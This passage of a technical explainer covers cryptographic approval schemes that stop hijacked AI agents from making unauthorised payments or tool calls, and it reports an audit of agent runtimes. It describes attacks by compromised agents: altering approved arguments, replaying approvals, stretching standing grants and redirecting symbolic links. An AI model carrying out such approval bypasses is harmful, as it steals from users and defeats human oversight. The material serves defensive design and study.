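AEGIS and the signature rule cover different losses. Half a second is fast enough to interrupt the theft of a large dataset, but a payment may be gone by then. A gateway that requires a signature refuses an unsigned payment before it happens. A behaviour profile may not help with the payment at all, because if it allows the agent to use the payment tool, sending 2,000 dollars to the wrong account involves the same tool and server as sending 200 dollars to the supplier. However, users won't sign for every file that an analysis job opens,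 and the agent's requests to its own language model don't pass through an approval gateway. An organisation that runs agents on sensitive data therefore has reason to use both.

### Chains of agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. A user might ask agent A to close the month's accounts. A passes the unpaid invoices to agent B, and B delegates the payments to agent C. If an attacker hijacks A after these handovers, B and C still hold valid credentials, and a gateway that checks only C's identity and permissions will still allow the payments.

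Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a model for this case. It separates what an agent may do at most from what it may do at the moment. Let *D* be the set of actions that C may perform under this chain of delegation. *D* can't contain anything that some link in the chain didn't pass on. Let *E*(*t*) be the set of actions the system allows C at time *t*. The basic constraint is

*E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*.

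A policy outside the agents' control can shrink *E*(*t*) when the security of any agent in the chain changes. It can restore actions later, but never beyond *D*. The decision point evaluates each request separately, so earlier permissions don't carry over.

In the main worked example, C may read and write a resource, and the policy makes writing, but not reading, depend on A's security. When a report arrives that A's security has deteriorated, C keeps its credentials and can still read, but the enforcement point refuses C's next write. The system also refuses the write if the required report on A is missing or too old, so an attacker gains nothing by suppressing the report.

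Restrictions can also travel up the chain. If C reads a malicious document, the policy can limit the branch of work that depends on C, including B's part in it, without restricting B's other tasks. Khan and Syed present these cases as consequences of their rules and haven't yet tested the model on running agents. The model also relies on a separate system to detect that an agent has been hijacked, which is often the hardest part.

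For a payment whose exact details the user has signed, the gateway doesn't need to detect whether an attacker controls any agent in the chain, however long the chain is. If C submits a 200-dollar payment to the supplier with the user's signature, none of A, B or C can change the payee or amount without invalidating the signature.

Agent-ZTA is more useful where a signature covers future actions. Suppose the user signs a standing grant on Monday for five payments to the supplier, and on Tuesday a monitoring system reports that A is compromised. The grant is still valid, so a gateway that checks only the signature and its limits allows the remaining payments. A gateway that also follows Khan and Syed's model can suspend them until someone investigates.

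### Official guidance on agents

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft plan for a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). They intended to draw on SP 800-207 and asked how zero-trust principles could apply to agents' permissions. Two of their other questions are close to the signature rule: how to connect an agent's identity with a human's when a person has to approve something, and how to trace an agent's action back to a human authorisation that nobody can later deny. They did not answer these questions in the draft. It received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

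In August, NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, recommended giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them, because if an agent uses its user's password, no one can tell which of the two acted. It also recommended short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies gave similar advice and warned that a compromised agent can approve payments and still look legitimate in the logs. A user's signature would help because an investigator could check which payments the user's key had signed.

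Fisher and Galluzzo, however, are wary of relying heavily on human approval. They compare it to attacks in which a thief with a stolen password sends repeated login prompts until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. Agents that ask too often also lead users to approve by habit, and such approvals no longer establish who is accountable. The problem is worse with signatures than with ordinary prompts, because a signature given by habit is still strong evidence against the user.

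The guidance is still developing. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that let software use a service, in September. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued the blog series in October. The NCCoE is still inviting comments on its project, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI).

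### What still needs trust

Zero trust still requires someone to trust whatever does the verifying, so its common summary, "never trust, always verify", can't be followed literally. Under the signature rule, this means trusting at least four things.

The first risk is the gateway. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised policy administrator could grant access that the rules forbid, and that an employee who can edit the rules could change them by mistake or on purpose. They recommend logging and auditing every change. The risk is greater when the gateway also holds the bank credential, because an attacker who controls it can pay anyone without a signature.

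The user's device must use the key only when the user acts, which depends on how it stores the key. The display must show the payment that the key is about to sign. Finally, the gateway must record the correct public key for each user at enrolment. An attacker who gets their own key registered under the user's name can sign anything, and the gateway will accept it. The procedure for replacing a lost phone creates the same risk.

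So the rule mostly relocates trust. Privileged actions no longer require trusting the agent, but they require more trust in the gateway and the user's device. NIST's aim is also limited, since Rose and colleagues write that uncertainty cannot be eliminated and set out to shrink the zones of implicit trust. The other designs have trusted parts too. AEGIS depends on the operating system's kernel and the cluster's job scheduler, and Agent-ZTA depends on its policy and delegation records.

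Moving trust away from the agent is worthwhile if the new trusted parts are easier to defend, and there is a good case that they are. Any text an agent reads can change what it does, and nobody knows how to rule that out. A gateway checks a signature against a public key, and the wording of an invoice can't change the result. Programmers can also test and audit this check far more thoroughly than they can a language model.

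However, the gateway also concentrates risk. A flaw in a gateway that serves a thousand users endangers all of them, whereas a hijacked agent endangers one user's money. Besides checking signatures, real gateways interpret arguments that an attacker may have chosen, apply policies and store credentials, and each of these tasks can introduce errors. The tradeoff is still a good one for payments and similar actions, as long as the gateway stays simple and runs on a separate machine.

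A bank could remove the gateway from the four things the user must trust by checking the signature itself, using the user's public key and its own record of used approvals. An attacker who took over the gateway could then block payments but not make unapproved ones. The user would still depend on the device, the display and the bank's enrolment procedure.

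## Why a new approval cannot be made without the key

A gateway, or a bank that checks signatures itself, accepts any payment that comes with a valid signature, so the scheme depends on nobody being able to produce one without the user's key. An attacker who controls the agent has the public key and every approval the user has given so far, and can ask for more. Cryptographers have a standard definition of security against such an attacker. Yu and colleagues build on it to prove that SUDP, their protocol for letting an agent use a secret without holding it, resists forgery.

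### The forgery game

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest published the definition of existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack in 1988. It takes the form of a game between an attacker and a referee.

1. The referee generates a key pair, keeps the private key and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses a message, and the referee returns a signature on it. The attacker can repeat this many times and can choose each message after studying the earlier signatures.
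3. The attacker submits a message with a signature. The attacker wins if the signature is valid and the referee never signed that message.

A signature scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of winning. Let ε_sig be the highest such chance.

The rules favour the attacker. "Existential" means that the attacker wins by forging a signature on any new message, even a meaningless string of characters, whereas a thief needs a signature on a working payment order. "Chosen-message" means that the referee signs any message the attacker asks it to.

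These rules fit a hijacked agent well. An agent that has handled its user's payments for a year may have seen thousands of signatures. It can also influence what the user signs, for example by proposing many small, plausible payments with slightly different amounts. The game gives the attacker even more power than this, because a real user sometimes refuses to sign. If the scheme is unforgeable, even a very long record of old approvals doesn't help anyone make a new one.

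The attacker can also win by any method, including working out the private key or forging a single signature without learning the key.

A second valid signature on an old message doesn't count as a forgery. In ECDSA, the most common signature algorithm based on elliptic curves, a signature consists of two numbers, and anyone can negate one of them to get a different valid signature for the same message. A gateway that detected replays by comparing signatures would miss the altered copy, so SUDP tracks nonces instead.

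### How SUDP handles a payment

In SUDP the custodian holds the bank credential and checks approvals. A 200-dollar payment to the supplier goes through five steps.

1. The agent sends the custodian a description *o* of the operation. It specifies the type of action, the credential to use, the payee, the amount, an expiry time and the number of times the custodian may carry it out.
2. The custodian generates a random token *r*, which serves as the nonce. It stores *r* for a few minutes and sends *o* and *r* to the user's device.
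3. The device displays *o*. If the user approves, the device computes β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)) and signs β with the user's key. H is the hash function SHA-256, and ‖ means that the pieces are joined end to end. The label is a fixed text that keeps approvals separate from anything else the protocol hashes.
4. The device sends *o*, *r* and the signature to the custodian. The custodian deletes *r* from its store, or refuses the request if *r* is missing or too old. It then checks the expiry time, recomputes β from the *o* and *r* it received, and verifies the signature with the user's public key.
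5. If every check succeeds, the custodian makes the payment with the bank credential and returns the result to the agent.

If the attacker changes the amount to 2,000 dollars before the user signs, the device displays 2,000 dollars. If the attacker changes it afterwards, H(*o*) changes, which changes β, and the signature no longer matches. The failed attempt also uses up the token, so the attacker can't use it to try other changes.

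The touch that approves the payment also makes the device derive a second key. The custodian needs this key to decrypt the bank credential and doesn't keep it in permanent storage, so a thief who copies the custodian's disk can't read the credential. Someone who controls the custodian while it is making a payment can still read the credential from memory, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, a complete call took 1.21 milliseconds, of which SUDP accounted for 0.76. Under a standing grant, each further call took 0.52 milliseconds in total.

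### What the theorem claims

Yu and colleagues define a larger game that covers the whole protocol, not just its signatures. The user's device and the custodian follow the rules. The attacker controls the agent and the network, except for a protected channel that carries approvals from the device to the custodian. The attacker can request tokens, have the device sign any operation with any token, and deliver the resulting approvals late, in the wrong order or not at all. It can also send the custodian made-up approvals.

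The user in this game approves everything. That is unrealistic, but it makes the result stronger, because a more careful user would give the attacker fewer signatures to study.

The attacker wins if the custodian accepts an approval whose operation and token the user's passkey never signed together. Getting the user to sign the 2,000-dollar payment therefore doesn't count as a win. The attacker also wins if the custodian accepts the same token twice, or carries out an operation after it expires or more often than the user allowed. An honest custodian prevents late or excess executions by checking the clock and keeping count.

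The paper's Theorem 2 limits the attacker's chance of winning:

chance of winning ≤ *N* · ε_sig + ε_cr + *q*² / 2^λ

*N* is the number of passkeys the user has enrolled, and ε_sig is the best chance of winning the forgery game against one of them. ε_cr is the best chance of finding a collision (two different inputs with the same hash). *q* is the number of tokens the attacker requests, and λ is the token length in bits.

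### The proof

Suppose the custodian accepts an approval that the user's device never made. Its signature is valid for some value β, and either the passkey has signed β before or it hasn't.

If the passkey has never signed β, the attacker has forged a signature, and anyone could use this attacker to win the 1988 game. They would install the referee's public key as one of the user's *N* passkeys, picked at random. They would run the rest of SUDP themselves and pass any signing request for that passkey to the referee. The attacker couldn't tell this from a real run of SUDP, so there would be a one-in-*N* chance that its forgery was for the planted passkey, which would win the game. If the attacker succeeds against SUDP with probability *p*, this method wins with probability *p*/*N*. That can't exceed ε_sig, so *p* is at most *N* · ε_sig.

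If the passkey has signed β before, it did so for a different operation or a different token, so two different inputs have produced the same β. If the values joined in the outer hash differ, the outer hash has a collision. Otherwise the token and H(*o*) are the same while the operations differ, and the inner hash has a collision, provided that different operations are always encoded as different bytes. For example, the attacker would need a harmless payment order and a fraudulent one with the same hash. The chance of finding a collision in either hash is at most ε_cr.

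The remaining case is a repeated token, which would allow a replay. The custodian deletes each token when an approval first uses it, so it can accept the same value twice only if its random generator produces that value twice. Among *q* tokens there are fewer than *q*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^λ, so the chance of any match is less than half of *q*²/2^λ.

Adding up the three limits gives the theorem. Yu and colleagues wrote the proof by hand and left a machine-checked analysis to later work.

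### A worked example

A user has enrolled a phone, a laptop and a separate security key, so *N* = 3. The attacker requests *q* = 2^30 tokens, a little over a billion, and each token has λ = 128 bits. The last term is then

(2^30)² / 2^128 = 2^60 / 2^128 = 2^−68,

or about one in 300 billion billion. An attacker who sent 1,000 requests a second would reach a billion in about twelve days. After a full year at that rate, the term would still be below 2^−58.

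The other two terms have no exact value and can only be estimated from known attacks. Suppose the attacker can perform 2^80 computing steps. A random search would then have about a 2^−97 chance of finding a SHA-256 collision. The best published general method for recovering a private key on P-256, the elliptic curve that SUDP uses, would have roughly a 2^−96 chance of success for each key. On these estimates, the attacker's best chance would be the repeated token, though that is also unlikely.

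These estimates are less certain than the 2^−68 limit on repeated tokens, which follows from simple arithmetic as long as the tokens are random. Nobody has proved that ε_sig is small for any signature scheme in common use. Cryptographers believe it because many people have tried and failed to break these schemes, but a new attack could suddenly change the estimate.

A six-digit code, like the ones many services send by text message, offers much weaker protection. Each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. If a gateway allows five guesses per code before issuing a new one, an attacker who goes through 100,000 codes has about a 39% chance of guessing at least one. Such codes are safe only if the gateway strictly limits attempts.

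Limiting attempts can't protect a signature, because an attacker can test guesses against the public key without contacting the gateway. The signature is safe only if there are too many possibilities to search, and 2^80 steps is still too many. A code also isn't tied to a particular payment, so if the user types it into the chat, the agent can use it to approve a different one.

### What the proof takes for granted

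Yu and colleagues use several premises to derive the theorem and the wider claim that SUDP runs only what the user approved. The table shows what an attacker could do if one of these premises failed.

| Premise | What the attacker could do without it |
|---|---|
| The signature scheme is unforgeable. | Sign the 2,000-dollar payment without the user's key. |
| Different operations have different encodings, and nobody can find hash collisions. | Obtain a signature on one payment and use it for another with the same bytes or the same hash. |
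| The custodian recorded the user's real public key at enrolment. | Register a key of its own and approve anything. |
| The custodian is honest, its tokens are random and its token store is intact. | Skip the signature check, or restore a used token and repeat a payment. |
| The description includes every detail that affects the payment. | Leave out the account number and supply it after the user has signed. |
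| The user's device displays the description faithfully. | Show 200 dollars while the device signs 2,000. |
| The custodian's action depends only on the approved description, anything it fixes by hash, and the stored secret. | Have the user approve a payment to "supplier", then change the account listed under that name in an address book. |

A failure of the signature scheme, enrolment or the custodian can let an attacker create a new approval without the user. The remaining failures let an attacker misuse a signature the user did make. The loss may be the same for someone whose agent has been hijacked, but the remedies differ. For example, a stronger signature algorithm doesn't help if the signed description omits the account number.

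Only the signature scheme and the hash function appear in the formula as probabilities. The other premises either hold or don't, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often they fail in practice, so 2^−68 is not the chance that a payment goes wrong. A programmer who forgets to include a field in the description, or malicious software on the device that holds the key, is far more likely to cause trouble than a repeated token.

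### Can attackers now break the signatures?

In 2026, mathematicians attacked the first premise directly, with considerable help from AI. Most of the published progress concerns RSA, an older signature and encryption scheme. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key.

In September Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). Factoring gets steeply harder as the number gets longer, and 896 bits is far short of the 2,048-bit keys in common use.

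A way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key appeared in the same month. Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) relays a report that the method cuts the computing resources needed by orders of magnitude. The 1988 definition covers this kind of attack because it counts every forgery as a win for the attacker. A definition that required only that the private key stay secret would have missed it.

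In November, Google DeepMind announced two results on 1024-bit RSA, a key length now used mainly in old systems. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made signatures easier to forge and found a more efficient way to factor keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, writes that the computation needed fell by a factor of 3.5 and that one forgery takes four billion requests.

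If the user had to touch a sensor for each request, four billion requests would take about 127 years at one touch per second without a break. A server that signs automatically lacks this protection. Factoring a key requires no requests, so a gateway should refuse 1024-bit RSA keys even if it requires a touch for each request.

In SUDP's standard configuration, passkeys sign with ECDSA on the curve P-256, which depends on a different mathematical problem from RSA. The public key is a point on the curve, computed by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times, and the attacker has to find that number. The fast factoring methods have no known counterpart for well-chosen curves, so the RSA results don't apply directly.

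This became less reassuring on 2 December, when three US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption.

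On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid, and he too saw no immediate threat.

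*AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) points out that the companies haven't disclosed which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost, or whether it would require a quantum computer. The same newsletter reports that on 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, the curve SUDP uses. Certificate authorities are the organisations that vouch for websites. Chrome's decision applies to website certificates, not passkeys, and may only be a precaution. Nobody has published an attack that forges P-256 signatures, but the estimate of 2^−96 is based on published methods, and there are now unpublished ones.

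### Quantum computers and replacement signatures

A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and ECDSA, because it could use an algorithm Peter Shor devised in 1994 to compute the private key from the public key. No such machine exists yet, and according to CyberScoop, nobody can say for certain when one will.

The signature scheme only has to be secure on the day the custodian checks the approval. Forging an approval for a payment made years ago gains nothing, because the custodian has long since deleted the token. Encrypted messages need protection for longer, because a spy can record the traffic now and read it once a machine exists that can break the encryption.

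There are two exceptions. First, signed approvals also serve as evidence. Once anyone can forge signatures with an old key, a stored approval proves that the user made it only if an independent record shows that it existed before then. Second, SUDP sends the key that unlocks the bank credential from the device to the custodian over an encrypted channel, and one version of that channel also relies on P-256. An attacker who recorded the traffic and copied the custodian's encrypted store could one day recover the credential and make payments without any approval, unless the bank had replaced it by then.

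The theorem holds for any unforgeable signature scheme, not just ECDSA, so a custodian can switch to a post-quantum scheme, which is designed to resist quantum computers. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses found by the two companies don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in those standards and urges organisations to speed up the switch to them.

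Newer schemes have been studied for less time, though. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for a further post-quantum standard. An Anthropic researcher working with the model Mythos Preview found the attack in July. It is sensible to use a scheme that NIST has already standardised and to build the gateway so that its operators can replace the scheme again.

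The change requires a software update at the gateway, passkey devices that support the new algorithm, and a new key enrolled by every user. A rushed migration could therefore weaken the premise about enrolment while repairing the one about signatures.

### Proving that a policy allows the request

An agent can also attach cryptographic evidence other than a signature to a request, such as a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes that an agent use such a proof to show that its request satisfies a policy.

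The gateway receives the agent's identifier, a hash of the request, a hash of the circumstances, the policy version, a nonce and a time. The agent doesn't reveal its secret, the full request or any private attributes. A single proof shows that the agent holds the secret behind its identifier, that the request and circumstances match their hashes, and that the policy allows the request given the private attributes. The paper's proof of concept implements parts of this design with Groth16, a proof system known for its short proofs, but doesn't yet include the hash of the circumstances.

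This offers privacy that an ordinary signature doesn't. Suppose a policy allows payments of up to a tenth of an account's balance. The agent could prove that a payment is within the limit without revealing the balance.

The proof does not protect against a hijacked agent that stays within the policy. The secret in the proof belongs to the agent, so an attacker who controls the agent has it too. If the policy allows a payment of 2,000 dollars to a new account, the attacker can produce a valid proof that the payment complies, even though the user never asked for it. A user's signature shows that the user's key approved this payment, but not that the payment complies with any policy.

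The two could be combined in a policy that requires the user's signature on the request as one of the private attributes. The agent could not then complete the proof without the user, and the gateway could confirm the approval without seeing the payment details. The gateway would still depend on ε_sig, and also on the proof system's assumptions. Groth16 needs a one-time setup, and anyone who keeps the secret values from that setup can prove false statements. It also relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer would threaten it too.

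Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also stress that proving a request is permissible doesn't prove that the same action ran afterwards. They treat connecting the two as an open problem. SUDP addresses it by having the custodian both check the approval and carry out the payment. This works only if nothing the agent controls can affect the payment between those two steps.

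## Tying the signature to one exact action

A gateway can correctly check an unforgeable signature and still send 2,000 dollars to the wrong account, because unforgeability guarantees only that the user's key signed certain data. If that data identifies a session, a tool or a run but omits the payee and the amount, the signature will also verify for a fraudulent payment.

Many runtimes pause a run, which is one execution of an agent on a task, before a payment and save its state, including the arguments of the waiting tool call. If the user signs "run 58 may continue", an attacker who can edit the saved state can change the payee and the amount before the run resumes. The signature is still valid because the user did allow run 58 to continue. Signing "the agent may use the payment tool" leaves the same gap because it covers every payment.

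This has happened in released software. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three deployed agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover the action that ran, even though nothing had changed between the two. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting an approved script. The collection doesn't show how common these failures are.

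### A precedent in European payment law

European banks already have to tie approvals to individual payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for strong customer authentication, in which the payer uses at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, something they have, or a physical trait such as a fingerprint. The result is an authentication code that the bank checks. For remote electronic payments, Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking:

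- The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The code that the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

Article 4 also requires that the bank accept each code only once and that nobody be able to forge a code or derive a new one from old ones. Together, the two articles come close to what zero-trust approval requires. If an attacker changes 200 dollars to 2,000 after the payer has approved, the code becomes invalid.

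The regulation doesn't require a digital signature, so a bank may use a code that the bank could have computed itself. The regulation also covers only the amount and the payee. That is enough for a simple transfer, but an email has recipients, a subject, a text and attachments, and an attacker could do harm by changing any of them. Kodathala and colleagues extend dynamic linking to every argument of a tool call.

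The extension matters even for payments when they are made in batches. The code for a batch must be specific to the total amount and to the payees, but as worded, this doesn't fix how much each payee receives. Paying 200 dollars to a supplier and 2,000 to a landlord involves the same total and payees as paying 2,000 to the supplier and 200 to the landlord. SUDP rules out this swap by using a signature over the exact details of every payment in the batch.

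The law also exempts some payments. A bank may skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to 30 euros if the payer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. The bank may also skip it for payees on a list the payer has already approved, and for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee. Agent gateways make much the same exemptions through spending thresholds, lists of known payees and standing grants.

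### One action, one sequence of bytes

A signature covers a sequence of bytes, and a program can encode the same action as many different sequences. Both of these lines describe the 200-dollar payment in JSON, the text format that most tool calls use.

```json
{"payee": "supplier", "amount": 200.00, "currency": "USD"}
{"currency":"USD","payee":"supplier","amount":2e2}
```

The same action can be written in more than one way, and each version has a different hash. If the software that prepares the approval hashes one version and the gateway hashes another, the signature check fails even though nobody has tampered with anything. Both therefore need to use the same canonical encoding, a set of rules that allows only one way to write each action. The encoding must always produce the same bytes for the same action, or the gateway will refuse genuine approvals. It must also produce different bytes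 for any two different actions, because otherwise a signature on one will also be valid for the other.

The usual choice for JSON is RFC 8785, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*. It is an informational document, not an official internet standard. JCS removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names, keeps lists in their original order and writes every number in one fixed format. Both lines above then become:

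```json
{"amount":200,"currency":"USD","payee":"supplier"}
```

Numbers are a common source of errors. JCS follows JavaScript's number format, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 1E30 becomes 1e+30. A Python program that stores the amount as a decimal number normally writes 200.0, whereas JCS writes 200. This difference changes the hash, so the gateway refuses a payment that the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which uses Python's number format. Three of their five sample decimals would have produced a different hash in a checking program written in another language. This is a nuisance rather than a security hole, because it blocks valid approvals without letting false ones through.

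The opposite error, where two different actions produce the same hash, is more dangerous. If a programmer joins the account number and the amount without a separator before hashing them, a payment of 200 dollars to account 4471 becomes "4471200", and so does a payment of 1,200 dollars to account 447. A signature on either payment is then valid for both, even if the hash function has no weakness.

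JSON prevents this by labelling and separating the fields, but JCS can still merge two actions if programmers use it carelessly. It treats numbers as double-precision values, which can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion. If a program stores the account numbers 12345678901234567 and 12345678901234568 as numbers, both become the second. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such long numbers as text. They also forbid two fields with the same name in one object. If a payment had two "amount" fields, one program might read 200 and another 2,000.

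Two requests for the same action can have different canonical bytes, even when both are canonicalized correctly. JCS leaves text unchanged, so "Billing@example.com" and "billing@example.com" give different hashes, although the mail almost always reaches the same inbox. Fatmi's *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control layer for agents, therefore puts actions into a common form before doing anything else, so that equivalent requests from different agent frameworks look identical. This conversion must preserve differences that matter. Converting file names to lower case would be a mistake on a system where "Report" and "report" are separate files, because approval to delete one would then cover the other.

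### Agent Step-Up, step by step

Agent Step-Up combines canonical encoding with the passkey signature. When the agent requests the 200-dollar payment, the following happens.

1. The agent sends the tool call to the gateway. It can add an explanation in its own words, but the explanation never becomes part of the action.
2. The gateway builds a record of the action. The record contains the tool, the type of action, every argument with its type, all recipients or accounts, the user, the session, the agent and an expiry time. The gateway also normalises the arguments, for example by converting email addresses to lower case and writing file paths out in full.
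3. The gateway computes the action digest *h* = H(JCS(record)), where H is SHA-256. If the policy requires approval, it stores the record and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending approval.
4. The user opens the approval page on their phone. The page comes directly from the gateway and shows the action from the stored record. If the user approves, the passkey signs a challenge *c*, defined below.
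5. The gateway checks the signature against the user's public key and keeps it as a receipt.
6. The agent repeats its request with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored record.

The challenge is

*c* = H(JCS({tag, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*})).

The tag is a fixed text that marks the data as an Agent Step-Up approval, *id* is the approval identifier, and *n* is the nonce. The last value, *g*, is the digest of a standing grant if the user has given one, and is otherwise empty. Because the five values are labelled fields of a JSON object, they can't run together like the account number and the amount in "4471200". SUDP joins its values end to end, which is also safe because each has a fixed length.

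Each tool has a closed list of arguments, and in step 2 the gateway refuses a call that contains any other. A payment can have only one amount and one currency. Without that limit, an attacker could add a second, negative amount to make the sum small, and a policy that checked the sum could then allow the payment while the bank sent a large amount.

Step 6 is the main protection against substitution. The attacker can send any arguments with the second request, but the gateway executes only the stored record. If the digest of those arguments differs from the approved one, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing. Executing the agent's second request after comparing the digests would be safe only if the comparison and the execution read the request in exactly the same way. Executing the stored record also limits the damage from a mistake in normalisation, because if the gateway wrongly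 drops a detail from the record, the action that runs lacks that detail too.

If the gateway can't carry out the action itself, it can issue a short-lived token that contains the digest, and the bank or other service checks the token before acting. The bank has to compute the same digest from the payment it is about to make, so the two organisations have to agree on the encoding.

The extra work takes little time. On a laptop, the gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that required approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature, not counting network delays or the time the user takes to decide.

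### Attacks after the user has approved

To measure the effect of binding, which means tying an approval to one exact action, Kodathala and colleagues built several approval designs as settings of the same gateway. In the "unbound" setting, the user's passkey signs an approval of the run or session. They then scripted a compromised agent to try four things after the user had approved something harmless:

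- change the arguments of the approved call;
- use the approval a second time;
- stretch a standing grant to a new recipient;
- redirect a symbolic link, a file name that points to another file, so that the approved name leads somewhere else.

All four attacks succeeded every time against unbound approval and never against Agent Step-Up. Changing the arguments and redirecting the link also succeeded every time against one-time codes, because a code contains nothing about the call it unlocks. The researchers judged success by a mock record of what had happened to the money, files and messages, so an agent couldn't distort the count by lying.

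For three of the attacks, the result follows almost directly from the design. The gateway never executes the agent's later arguments, so they can't mislead it, however inattentive the user is. The trials mainly confirm that the software follows the design. No stretched-grant attack succeeded in this test either, but that result is less reliable because the simulated user read the main fields of each request. The same attack often succeeded against a simulated user who sometimes approved requests without reading them. The scripts also tried only one technique per scenario, so a more inventive attacker might find gaps they missed.

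### What agent runtimes do by default

Most developers use the approval step that comes with their agent runtime instead of building a gateway. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes to find out what that step guarantees. For nine of them, they wrote a test program and ran it in isolation, with a scripted stand-in for the language model so that the model's behaviour couldn't affect the outcome. They reviewed the tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its code. They didn't test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, which are proprietary.

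In the binding test, the researchers checked who could change an action after someone had approved it. They didn't count edits by the approver, who is entitled to make them. A runtime failed if anyone who could use its documented function for resuming a paused run could also change what would execute. It partially passed if only someone who could write to the storage where it kept paused runs could make such a change. It passed if neither kind of access allowed the change.

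They could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one was partial and four failed.

| Runtime and version | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | pass | It ties each call's identifier to one set of arguments and rejects a resumed run with different ones. |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 (code approval) | pass | It executes exactly the code that the approver saw. |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | pass | The arguments stay on the server. |
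| Google ADK 2.12.0 | partial | It rejected all five mismatched confirmations, but someone who can write to the session store can replace the arguments. |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | fail | It executes whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes. |
| Agno 3.1.3 | fail | It also takes the arguments from the saved state. |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | fail | It takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies. |
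| CrewAI 1.15.27 (tool-call hook) | fail | Another piece of code that runs after the approval can change the arguments. The researchers rate this gap as low severity. |

Passing this test guarantees less than it seems to. In these runtimes the approval step usually runs inside the agent's own process, so an attacker who has fully compromised the agent can answer it directly. The researchers concluded from reading the runtimes' interfaces that none produces a signed record that an outsider could check. The MCP software development kit passed because the arguments never leave the server, but the user's answer doesn't refer to those arguments. In a separate test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical approval requests, and both payments ran after the answer "accept".

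These failures can also persist after disclosure. Arun Kumar had reported that actions could be changed after approval in Agno versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9, and named the problem "loopjacking". Kodathala and colleagues ran the same test on versions 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the newest at the time, and could still change the action in all three. Version 3.1.3 did, however, stop executing the same approved call twice in ordinary use.

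The audit covers each runtime's default behaviour in October 2026, and a new release could change any of these results. Developers can close several of the gaps by resuming runs only from a trusted service and storing each approval with its own nonce.

An AI extension for the web publishing system TYPO3 needed a repair of this kind. Its developers had tied approvals of an agent's pending tool calls to a digest on only one of two screens. The other screen sent no digest, so it could be used to approve calls it had never displayed. The developers moved the digest computation into one component that serves both the display and the check, because two separate versions could come to differ without anyone noticing.

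### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies this binding to online purchases. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2 has gone to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, whose working groups are continuing to standardise it.

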